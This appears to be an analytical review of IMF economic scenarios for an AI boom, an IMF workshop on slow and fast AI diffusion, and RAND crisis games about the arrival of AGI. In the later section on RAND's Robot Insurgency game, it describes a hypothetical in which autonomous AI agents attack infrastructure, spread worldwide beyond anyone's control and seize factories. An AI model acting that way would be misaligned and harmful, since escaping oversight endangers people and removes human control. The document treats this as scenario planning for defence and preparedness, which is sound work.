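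Prices would be a better sign, though they are hard to interpret. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that memory chips have become expensive enough to affect the prices of consumer goods in some advanced economies. But a more expensive chip can still be better value if its performance has risen by more than its price. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) cites preliminary OECD evidence that AI data centre infrastructure has become 20 percent cheaper since 2023 after adjusting for quality.

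The United States imports much of its AI hardware, so higher hardware prices raise American inflation. The Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive even for people who have nothing to do with AI. Government budgets could also suffer. Suppose a government owes as much as its country's annual GDP and refinances a fifth of that debt each year. If its borrowing costs rose by 0.7 percentage points, it would pay an extra 0.14 percent of GDP in the first year, and an extra 0.7 percent a year once it had refinanced everything. Either amount would be more than the extra tax it could collect from an economy only 0.2 percent larger.

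The main winners are the companies that own scarce capacity. The OECD has found that rising component prices already concentrate profits in a few producers. Workers could lose out, as they do in Anthropic's simulation when capital is scarce. The IMF's scenario covers national output and prices, so it can't confirm this.

### When investors lose confidence

The correction scenario begins when AI's productivity gains fail to arrive on schedule and investors lower their estimates of technology profits. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) points out that competition could reduce profit margins even if the gains are real, and this could also cause shares to fall. If five companies sell equally good AI accountants, competition may make bookkeeping so cheap that their shareholders earn very little. So even someone who expects AI to become extremely capable has reason to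 prepare for a crash.

A serious AI incident could also set one off. Georgieva mentions cyberattacks and unsettling events involving the most advanced models. The OECD estimates that a single severe AI failure in the United States would cost between $11 billion and $85 billion, depending on the case. Even $85 billion is small relative to the US economy, so most of the damage to world output would have to come from how investors, banks and customers reacted.

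According to Igan, if shares fell, shareholders would have less wealth and spend less. Technology companies would cut investment, and the Asian firms that make their hardware would lose orders. Trouble in the share market can also spread to government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for countries that never benefited from the boom.

The way companies finance AI could make the fall worse. The largest cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend money on those companies' data centres. If a developer earns less than expected, its backer may lose both an investment and a customer. Georgieva also notes that these cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, so lenders now share more of the risk.

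In this scenario, world output is 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028, a loss of about four months of normal growth. The United States loses 1.8 percent, or about nine months of growth. The rest of the world must lose less than the world average. For example, if the United States and the Asian suppliers made up half of world output, other countries would lose about 0.45 percent.

Press reports give different figures for the fall. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the fall in world growth at up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. That is a change in one year's growth, while the 1.1 percent is a gap in the level of output, which also depends on earlier years. Both could be correct. If the boom first lifted output 0.2 percent above the baseline by the end of 2027, losing 1.3 points of growth in 2028 would leave it about 1.1 percent below. The 1.1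 percent figure is better for planning because Igan gave it directly and the IMF charts the scenarios' effects on the level of GDP.

Other institutions get results of a similar size. Bloomberg's economists simulated a 20 percent fall in US shares together with a pause in data centre investment, and found that world GDP would be 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion. The OECD modelled falling share prices combined with persistently expensive energy, and found that they would take about 0.7 percentage points off world growth in 2027. The IMF and Bloomberg results are similar partly because both assumed the same fall in US shares. US shares lost roughly half their value after the dot-com boom, so a fall much larger than 20 percent is possible.

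The correction would hurt the world economy nearly twice as much as strong returns would help it, so strong returns would have to be almost twice as likely as the correction for the two to balance out. Because the IMF gives no probabilities, its scenarios can't show whether the AI boom's expected effect on the world economy is positive. But they show that a government that considers both outcomes equally likely should worry more about the correction.

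The scenarios also show why a central bank can't choose one interest rate in advance. Bottlenecks call for higher rates because inflation rises, while a crash would normally call for lower ones. Igan recommends that central banks explain how they would respond to different developments instead of promising a particular next step, and notes that some central banks already use scenarios for this.

### Countries outside the boom

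Most countries don't make AI hardware or build many data centres. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net imports of AI computing equipment in 2025. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its growth forecasts for several countries that supply the equipment, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Low-income countries that import energy and have few links to the technology industry have the worst prospects. By the IMF's count, 32 economies now produce 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April.

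War and energy prices explain part of that concentration, but AI could widen the gap for longer. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), an IMF working paper, compares high- and low-productivity scenarios in a model with many countries and industries. A country's gains depend on how much of its work AI can do, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary technology and data. In the model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

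Georgieva's figures help explain why. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent worldwide, and advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries. Exposure means that AI could change a job, for better or worse, so advanced economies have both the most to gain and the largest share of workers at risk. A poor country with little exposure would avoid much of that disruption and gain little from the boom, but a crash could still raise its borrowing costs.

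### How narrow the range is

The three IMF scenarios range from 1.1 percent below the baseline to 0.6 percent above it, while Anthropic's range from 1.6 to 32.4 percent above a path without AI. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic models only the United States, looks one year further ahead and counts AI's entire effect, but these differences can't account for most of the gap. AI raises productivity by 0.8 percent in ten years in the IMF's strong-returns scenario, and by more than ten times as much in less than four years in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

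In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) reject explosive growth but still expect faster growth than the IMF's best scenario. They regard 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable expectation for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, about twice the 2.3 percent that the IMF forecasts for the United States. In the IMF's best scenario, strong returns add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth through 2029.

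The IMF itself has used a wider range, estimating in January 2026 that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual world growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan ME's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. At the top of that range, output would be about 4 percent higher after five years than without AI.

None of the October scenarios includes AI that replaces most human labour. Their short horizon does not fully explain this, because AGI arrives at the end of 2028 in the fastest scenario that Korinek published in the IMF's own magazine. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a December 2025 workshop at which the IMF also considered slower and faster diffusion.

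There are good reasons to keep the main scenarios narrow. Finance ministries write budgets for the next year or two, and they need estimates of interest rates, exports and tax revenue. A loss of 1.1 percent of world output is enough to upset a budget, and a minister can check within months whether chip orders or share prices are moving as the scenario describes. The model may also be less reliable for large changes, because its estimates of how firms and households behave come from ordinary times and may not hold if wages collapse. So far there is little sign of such a collapse. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on employment overall, though IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations.

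IMF staff chose the size of the productivity gain that went into the model, so the narrow range of results is not evidence that the range of possible futures is narrow. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* contrasts Acemoglu's low estimate with a very different one that another paper got from the same formula. The IMF could add a fourth scenario with a much larger gain. That would help in studying growth and inflation, but to study mass automation, the model would also have to let income move from workers to the owners of capital.

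This omission matters most for the finance ministry that relies on wage taxes. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base, and urges governments to review their medium-term budgets. The three scenarios don't estimate how large that loss could be. The ministry can use them to decide how much to borrow next year, but it would need to add a scenario like Korinek's to decide whether it should still depend on wage taxes in 2035.

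## The IMF workshop on slow and fast diffusion of AI

On 10 and 11 December 2025, the IMF held a workshop on AI that replaces most human labour, a possibility that the October scenarios left out ten months later. The University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek heads, co-organised the workshop. The IMF published the lessons in April 2026 as Note 2026/002. The note builds on *AI Futures*, an article that Korinek and Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director of the IMF's fiscal department, wrote for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The note gives its authors' views, not official positions of the IMF or of the institutions that took part.

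### Six groups and two sessions

Economists and AI experts gave talks on the first day. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part in the scenario exercise in a closed session. The organisers split them into six groups of seven or eight, each with two facilitators. They gave each group one scenario and some of six fields to consider, such as employment or financial stability. In the first session, "Status Quo," the groups worked out what would happen if governments kept their current policies. In the second, "Governments Respond," they discussed which policies governments would probably adopt or should adopt.

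Each group considered only one scenario, so differences between the scenarios' results may partly reflect differences between the groups. If the organisers divided the work evenly, only one group considered each field in each scenario. The note also reports what participants expected but not how many expected it. Repeating an exercise helps to distinguish a common reaction from one group's opinion, and RAND has since drawn on 26 games about economic disruption from AI.

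The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works to see the benefits of transformative AI widely shared, helped write the scenarios and run the exercise. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* explains that this mission includes making people more aware of how much disruption AI could cause, which gives the trust a reason to favour disruptive scenarios. The IMF wanted such scenarios anyway. The programme for its *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the exercise as preparation for "out-of-distribution events," meaning events unlike those behind ordinary forecasts.

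### The same AI in two economies

In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. By the early 2030s, developers have combined it with robots and it can technically do most mental and physical work, which is only slightly short of AGI. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies and knew it was much faster than the typical economic forecast. The scenarios differ in how quickly firms and governments adopt the technology.

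The workshop fixed its assumptions about the technology, so the economists did not spend the day on when AGI will arrive. They focused instead on how AI would affect the economy, the question on which experts may disagree most. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, disagreement about the economic effects of AI's capabilities matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. However, the workshop had no scenario in which AI progress stalls, while the four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* include a slowdown. The IMF's groups therefore could not tell which of their proposals a government would regret if the technology fell short.

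In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, AI is powerful but many workers and firms struggle to use it. Many countries pass restrictive laws and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision slow the adoption of AI in services, while safety standards keep robots out of many mines, factories and building sites. Companies keep building data centres throughout 2026. In 2027 the financial returns disappoint, investors begin to doubt the leading developers' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble.

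In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, the law places few limits on AI, and AI agents help to spread it. A small number of large firms have the best models, data and computing power. AI works in finance, healthcare and education with very little supervision, robots build more robots, and some companies have no employees. People argue about AI constantly but take no strong steps to slow it down. Many people still have paid work, though employers increasingly see them as optional.

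Calling the slower scenario a baseline is unfortunate. It isn't the IMF's forecast, and it assumes AI far more capable than most forecasters expected. The note warns that policymakers cannot assume any single baseline for AI. Because the scenarios were called "baseline" and "runaway," some participants probably treated the slower one as the best guess, as Shell's managers did with a middle scenario.

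Besides slower diffusion, the slower scenario includes new regulation and a loss of investor confidence, unlike the faster one. This makes the "Status Quo" session harder to interpret, because the groups with the baseline scenario assumed no new policies in a world where governments had already introduced some. A bad result for those groups could come from slow adoption, the new laws or the events of 2027.

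### What happens if policy stays the same

| Field | In both scenarios | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI displaces workers; owners of capital gain most | Older workers keep jobs that younger ones can't get | Broad losses in services and industry |
| Tax base | Wage taxes shrink while social spending rises | Gradual but lasting pressure | Pressure may outrun governments' ability to adapt |
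| Inflation signals | Prices could rise or fall | Signals change more slowly | Large price changes; unemployment says little about spare capacity |
| Financial stability | Debt-financed investment, concentrated in a few firms | Investors lose confidence in 2027 (assumed) | Laid-off workers default on loans |
| Gaps between countries | Advanced economies gain most | National rules shape where capital goes | Capital leaves countries that aren't ready |
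| Migration | Less movement from poorer to richer countries | Some workers move to places that have automated less | Richer countries have more reason to restrict it |

Output grows in both scenarios, and faster in the runaway one, so all the outcomes in the table occur in economies that are getting richer on average.

Slower diffusion protects some workers more than others. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist in every shop, a chain can't easily dismiss the pharmacists it has, but it can use AI to avoid hiring new graduates. Participants expected younger workers to adapt more easily to jobs that use AI but also to face a higher risk of displacement. They expected some to give up looking for work. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking, so a government that watched only that rate could miss much of the damage.

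The number of jobs lost is also a poor guide to wages. On the first day, Neil Thompson of MIT presented research with David Autor about which tasks machines take over. Satellite navigation automated the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software automated the less expert part of an editor's job, leaving fewer editors, who do more skilled work for higher pay. By their measure, expertise accounts for about a third of the variation in wages between occupations.

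Ioana Marinescu presented a more reassuring model, written with Konrad Körding. In their model, AI takes over work that can be done remotely, and the people it displaces move into in-person work. Wages rise at first and may fall later, as more people share the same equipment, but they do not collapse. The next day's scenarios assumed that robots could do most physical work too, which would leave displaced workers few in-person jobs to move into. This assumption matters for retraining, because training a displaced accountant as an electrician helps only while robots can't wire buildings.

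### Lost taxes and earlier interest payments

When AI replaces workers, a finance ministry that relies on wage taxes loses more revenue if the AI company is foreign. In an invented example, a firm pays $1 million a year in wages, taxed at 25 percent, so the ministry collects $250,000. The firm then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs $300,000 a year, and the former staff find no other work. Wage taxes fall to $125,000. The firm saves $200,000, and a 20 percent tax on that profit brings in $40,000. The ministry has lost $85,000 before it pays any unemployment benefits. It can also tax the AI company's profits and staff if the company is domestic, but if the company is foreign, most of that revenue goes to another government.

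Participants therefore expected the problem to be worst in countries that buy AI services without producing them. Higher corporate taxes would recover only part of the loss, because companies can move their profits and countries compete to attract them.

Governments might also have to pay higher interest before they see any extra growth. Basil Halperin discussed this on the first day. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. Expecting a deadly catastrophe has the same effect, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. Suppose a government owes as much as its country's annual GDP, pays 3 percent interest and has an economy growing at 3 percent. If taxes cover its other spending, its debt remains equal to GDP. If interest rates rise to 5 percent while growth stays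 at 3 percent, the ratio of debt to GDP eventually rises by about 2 percentage points a year until faster growth arrives. In December 2025, however, market interest rates gave little sign that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

### Prices, banks and borders

The groups could not say whether prices would rise or fall, since building the machines pushes prices up while extra output and weaker spending by laid-off workers hold them down. A central bank would find it hard to measure these effects as they happened. When unemployment is high, firms can normally expand by hiring, so inflation is likely to stay low. If machines do most of the work, the limit on output may instead be electricity or chips, and both could be scarce while millions of people are out of work. The central bank would also be less sure of the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy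 nor slows it. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek says that investment in AI raises demand for savings and pushes the neutral rate up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push it down.

In the runaway scenario, people who lose their jobs stop repaying their loans, and banks with many such loans lose money and lend less to everyone else. This could happen even as productivity rises, because the gains go mainly to new companies and firms that use AI heavily, while the borrowers are people with the old jobs. Banks would also struggle to value their collateral. For example, a loan secured on a data centre is less safe if better chips make the equipment obsolete in two years.

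The 2027 disappointment is different because it was written into the scenario, so it can't count as evidence that slow diffusion leads to a crash. It was still a useful prompt. In October 2026, Georgieva listed disappointing revenue or earnings at AI developers among the main risks.

Participants also expected AI to undermine low-wage manufacturing, a common way for poor countries to grow. A clothing company may make its shirts in Bangladesh because wages there are low. If robots do the sewing, low wages matter less, and the company may prefer a country that has reliable electricity and is closer to its customers. Political resistance could still be stronger in richer countries, where more workers are exposed to AI.

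Economic scenarios for AI rarely include migration, which the two diffusion paths would affect differently. Fast, general automation would reduce rich countries' need for foreign workers and give politicians more reason to keep them out. If automation is uneven, a translator displaced in one country might move to another that still employs translators, though the incentive to move would last only until the second country automates translation too.

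### Connections without numbers

The groups' best contributions are links like these, between job losses and bank losses or between robots and migration. They are easy to miss when tax experts, bank supervisors and labour economists work separately. The groups also identified institutions that would fail for predictable reasons. For example, unemployment insurance that requires a record of steady employment would not cover a graduate who never got a first job.

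Brainstorming cannot measure how strong these connections are, and the note does not estimate how many jobs would be lost, how far tax revenue would fall or how likely either scenario is. With a model, readers can at least see where the numbers come from, though the numbers can vary enormously. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a calculation by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who inferred future growth from what technology companies are spending. They assumed that companies build data centres until another one would earn no profit. On that assumption, GDP by 2030 would be 5 percentage points higher if the productive AI sector reaches 8 percent of the economy, and 58 percentage points higher if it reaches 39 percent.

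AI reaches expert level only near the end of the five years the groups considered, so even very fast diffusion would leave expert-level AI little time to transform the economy in that period. Much of the disruption in the runaway scenario must therefore either come from weaker systems or occur in the 2030s. The difference matters to a ministry deciding whether to change its tax system in this parliament or the next.

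Participants' backgrounds may also have influenced the results. The outside institutions included the Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, RAND, MIT and the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Nobody came from an institution based in a low-income country, although much of the discussion was about what would happen to such countries. IMF staff know many of these economies well, but a finance official from one of them might have disputed some of the proposed remedies.

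### Policies that fit both scenarios

Several recommendations apply however quickly AI spreads. Participants wanted governments to tax economic rents, which are profits above what a company needs to stay in business, and to tax individuals' income from capital more effectively. They wanted support for people out of work to depend less on previous employment and to be quick to expand. They also thought governments might have to give small firms access to shared computing infrastructure or publicly provided AI models.

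In the fast scenario, a broad payment such as a universal basic income becomes easier to justify if few people can find work, and central banks may need tools other than interest rates. In a crisis, they might also have to lend to large financial firms that aren't banks. The note recommends overseeing these firms and ensuring they have enough capital beforehand, because firms that expect a rescue take more risks.

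Many of these measures depend on tasks that governments often do badly. Benefits may reach few of the people entitled to them because the forms are complicated or claimants are ashamed to apply. Poorer countries may lack both the money and the administrative capacity, and the note advises them to choose carefully what to do first.

Advising governments to help AI spread is in tension with warning that fast diffusion could overwhelm them. The note recommends encouraging adoption while supporting the people it harms, and it favours moving workers into new jobs over trying to impede the technology. This works if the support arrives quickly enough. If benefits take five years to reform and firms replace their staff in two, a government that subsidised adoption would have made its own problem worse.

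Participants also recommended avoiding blunt taxes on robots. Korinek's slides include a partial argument for such taxes, from work with Joseph Stiglitz. When redistribution is costly, it is efficient to also steer innovation away from technologies that hurt the lowest earners, and the slides list robot taxes as a possible example. But steering becomes less effective as labour becomes less important to the economy, so a robot tax would do more good early in the transition than in a fully automated economy.

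The note also calls for near-real-time data on who uses AI and for what, so that governments can tell which path they are on. Existing figures are hard to interpret. According to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, US employers attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Some employers may have blamed AI for layoffs that corrected earlier overhiring. Data on which tasks firms have stopped giving to people would be better evidence than the reasons firms give for layoffs.

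Another recommendation, which the October scenarios did not follow, is to analyse public finances under a lasting fall in the labour share.

### Other ways to divide the future

An earlier Windfall Trust workshop, described by the economist Tom Cunningham, had four scenarios: an incremental path, a runaway economy, a great pushback and a post-work society. Judging by their names, these scenarios separate two reasons AI may spread slowly. Organisations may take time to change, or people may refuse to let it spread. The IMF's baseline combines the two, so its exercise can't show which policies suit each kind of delay. A hospital that hasn't connected its AI to its patient records needs money and technicians, but these won't help if voters have banned the AI from making diagnoses. The IMF's exercise also has no scenario for a settled society without much paid work, partly because it looks only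 five years ahead.

The Trust has since helped to run workshops elsewhere, including one in Zurich that RegHorizon's *AI and the Swiss Economy* describes. In July 2026, the Trust and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, unions and civil society, brought 46 people to Washington, about a third of them from industry. The participants considered two scenarios for 2030 that differ in how the technology develops. In the Slow scenario, AI improves more and more slowly and mostly affects office work. In the Fast scenario, AI improves faster than it does now, robots advance too, and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

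Varying the technology allows for a possibility the IMF left out, that AI proves disappointing, but it makes causes harder to separate. If workers do worse in the Fast scenario, it could be because AI is more capable, firms adopt it sooner or robots compete for manual jobs. The IMF's design is better for studying diffusion, while the Partnership's is better for testing whether a policy would still work if the technology fell short.

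The Washington participants also voted on proposals, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. Like the IMF's groups, they favoured taxing the wealth that AI creates and making support less dependent on employment. The Windfall Trust helped to design both exercises and the Partnership took part in both, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the exercises were independent. The Washington groups disagreed about training. Those discussing the United States wanted more of it in both scenarios, while those discussing the rest of the world mostly thought it suited the Slow scenario and preferred public investment and social protection in the Fast one. Many participants worried that none of their proposals was large enough for the Fast scenario.

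They also disagreed about whether governments could prepare in advance. Some groups wanted triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically, but others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Choosing a trigger would also be difficult. In the Slow scenario, people get fewer hours and less predictable pay while the unemployment rate hardly changes, so a trigger tied to that rate would never go off.

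## Crisis games about the arrival of AGI

Some participants in the Washington workshop said that governments build large support schemes only after a crisis. RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance, so AI policy will probably develop through a series of incidents. They use games to find out what officials would need in such an incident.

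In a tabletop game, players talk through an invented crisis. Each player has a role, such as treasury secretary, learns about the crisis in stages, and has to recommend something before the next news arrives. The treasury secretary might have to decide whether to close the banks without knowing whether the attack on them is over. At the IMF's workshop, by contrast, groups spent a session discussing a scenario that laid out several years of change. Games are therefore better than workshops at revealing what officials don't know and where their departments would disagree, but worse for working out slow effects, such as changes in tax revenue over ten years.

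### A game from start to finish

RAND runs its "Day After AGI" games on its Infinite Potential platform. When the first report on them appeared in October 2025, the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the organisers. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, equivalent to about 13 people per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

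Players do not prepare for the games. In many games, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. The world is otherwise the same as today, except where the scenario changes it, so players can't assume that anyone has passed new laws or fixed known weaknesses.

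The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with news of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question an expert, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

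RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, and in every run the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They didn't think the government could do both. They asked for ways to identify an attacker faster, and for measures that would be useful whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

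Players predictably wanted to know the attacker's identity, since the designers withheld it in the first turn. The more informative finding is that the responses conflicted, because a government that mobilised against China in the first week would need China's cooperation in the second.

### Whether players return to the present

The games take their name from a method that RAND developed after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes games about the spread of nuclear weapons, in which 239 people from Washington's defence community took part. Teams of six to 12 advised the president first during a nuclear crisis, then after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the third step, called "The Day Before," they went back months or years and decided which policies would make the crisis less likely or less damaging. At each step, they addressed a memo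 to the president.

The AGI games keep the two crisis steps but often leave out the return to the present. Smith and colleagues describe the older method as an inspiration, and Girven calls the new games a modified version of it. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first decisions. Only some groups then discuss what someone should have done before the crisis.

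This omission can change the advice. The nuclear games focused on the threat of nuclear use, yet many players concluded that policy should aim to prevent such crises from becoming possible. The AGI games are based on the assumption that prevention will mostly come too late, and players who stay in the crisis throughout have little opportunity to challenge that assumption.

Players in a crisis game can also wish for preparations without having to live with them in ordinary times. In the Robot Insurgency games, every group wanted to be able to shut down infected machines. Two groups then discussed how the government would get emergency switches into so many products beforehand. They questioned whether working with all the companies involved was feasible, and raised concerns about civil rights and security. For example, a hacker could also use a switch that was meant to let the government stop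 every delivery robot.

When players don't return to the present, RAND's analysts have to work out what to prepare. They search the notes for things players asked for and things the discussion implied they needed. For Robot Insurgency, this produced seven main capabilities and five playbooks, each a plan for a particular kind of emergency. The players didn't have to fit these into a budget.

### Twenty-six games about economic disruption

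RAND published its main report on the economy, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, in November 2026. Sytsma (2026) wrote it with three RAND colleagues, drawing on 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society. If the games were of the usual size, between 260 and 416 people took part, counting repeat players once for each game.

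The games used two scenarios, one called Economic Crisis and the other Business and Civil Society. In the second, players act as business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). This is a useful alternative to having players act as presidential advisers, because companies decide most layoffs, and charities and unions often hear from the people affected before a ministry does.

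The report's main conclusion is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could quickly displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND also asked what the country would need when the economy, public acceptance of institutions and control of the technology might all collapse. Each failure could make the others worse. For example, a government that people no longer accept would struggle to collect an emergency tax to support laid-off workers.

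A game does not measure whether a crisis would outpace the government's response, because the scenario's writers decide how fast the crisis develops and the players judge from experience how fast a government can respond. Some tools can expand quickly, as US unemployment benefits did in 2020, but protecting office workers' income in Anthropic's extreme scenario would take several times as much money, for years. RAND's conclusion is plausible for a shock of that size, but much less plausible for Anthropic's substantial scenario, in which unemployment stays within its normal range.

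The conclusion also concerns only the government's tools. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND games, interviews and earlier research to study what others could do under existing laws. Employers and unions could plan how to move staff into other work. Insurers and large customers could insist on safety standards before they deal with an AI company. A small firm could at least list where it uses AI, make one executive responsible for it, and make sure a person can override important decisions.

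These measures cost little compared with a new benefits system, but competition could undermine the ones that protect jobs. An employer that keeps and retrains its accountants while rivals replace theirs with AI pays the whole cost. That cost grows the faster AI improves, so employers may offer the least voluntary help when workers most need it.

### Moonshots, viruses and criminals

Most of the other reports concern national security. The last game in the table was a joint project by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

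| Game | Runs | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then says it has AGI and asks for government support | Ways to check claims about AI's abilities |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unknown attacker turns out to be AI agents that nobody controls | Faster attribution, backup systems and a response plan |
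| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a competitor then appears with equal abilities, open weights and few safeguards | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis and independent testing |

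The same news often led players to opposite recommendations. In *Two Moonshots*, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's programme or speed up American companies. They often suggested investment and looser energy rules, and some would have given the companies access to classified data. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up part of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Groups totalling 119 people faced a similar choice in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), between restricting AI models and pursuing the people who might misuse them. Two hours of discussion was enough to identify these disagreements but not to resolve them.

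The FlowGPT game best shows how a second turn can test a plan. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals are using a model from a company the government has funded. Acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, but the government has some influence over it. In the second turn, the criminals can switch to a competing open-weight model, which people can run and modify on their own, so pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem.

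The officials spent part of the game debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. This is better evidence than an opinion about AI, since the players lost time the way a real cabinet might. A government that hasn't decided how many layoffs would justify emergency payments could have the same argument while people run out of savings.

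Players in both Two Moonshots and FlowGPT also found that they depended on companies' own accounts of what their AI could do, and wanted the government to be able to check those accounts itself. The two games involved different crises on different continents, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the same number of runs of one scenario would be. The findings are not fully independent, because RAND researchers worked on both games.

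### What repetition can and can't fix

Repeating a game helps find problems that most groups miss. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players realised that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks they needed to organise a response. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing such a problem, the chance that every group misses it is 32 percent with four groups and less than 0.1 percent with 26.

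However, repeating the game can't correct a mistake in the scenario, because every group works from the same one. If the designers of an economic game assume that firms will replace their staff in six months when five years is more realistic, all 26 groups will find that benefits arrive too late. Researchers could learn a lot from that agreement about how people respond to a six-month collapse, but not whether one is likely.

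The designers also write the second turn in advance. A Robot Insurgency group that shuts down every suspicious machine in the first turn will still find the AI agents spreading in the second. Millot and colleagues considered having another team play the opposing country and respond to each move. They rejected this partly because every game could develop differently, which would make the players' strategies hard to compare. A fixed script makes that comparison possible, but players can't find out whether their decisions would have worked.

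Few of the players would make these decisions in reality. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Such a group can't show how a defence secretary would behave, though it may know a lot about AI. The European games are better evidence on this point because all the players were senior officials, although they knew that nobody would suffer if they chose badly.

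A study's sponsor may also influence its conclusions. The US Air Force paid for the 1993 study, and its headquarters staff supplied 32 of the 239 players, more than any group except RAND. The study concluded that air power was "uniquely suited" to several of the missions it recommended. That may well have been correct, since the missions required attacks from beyond the range of enemy missiles, but an exercise for the Navy might have given more attention to ships.

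Playing can also change people's opinions. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six Day After exercises, run in 1995, about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran. Players almost always came to see the threat as more serious during the exercise. They may have learned how hard the problem was, or an alarming story may have persuaded them. The difference matters for the 26 economic games, because their main evidence that safety nets could fail is that players came to think so. RAND could measure the story's effect by asking players for their estimates before and after a game, and comparing them with a group given the same facts without the crisis.

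In RAND's procedure for the AGI games, notetakers record the discussion and analysts write the report, but there is no step for checking what players do afterwards. If a labour ministry sent officials to an economic game, someone could check a year later whether the ministry had written an emergency plan, and then test the plan with a surprise drill. Comparing that ministry with ministries that sent nobody would be better, though ministries that volunteer for such games are probably already more interested in preparing.

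A simpler comparison would be to repeat Robot Insurgency, as Smith and colleagues suggest, with players who can quickly identify the attacker, have better protected infrastructure, or have a ready-made playbook to criticise. If groups that can identify the attacker still can't agree on a response, investing in attribution would not be enough. These repeat games could also help rank the many capabilities that players requested.

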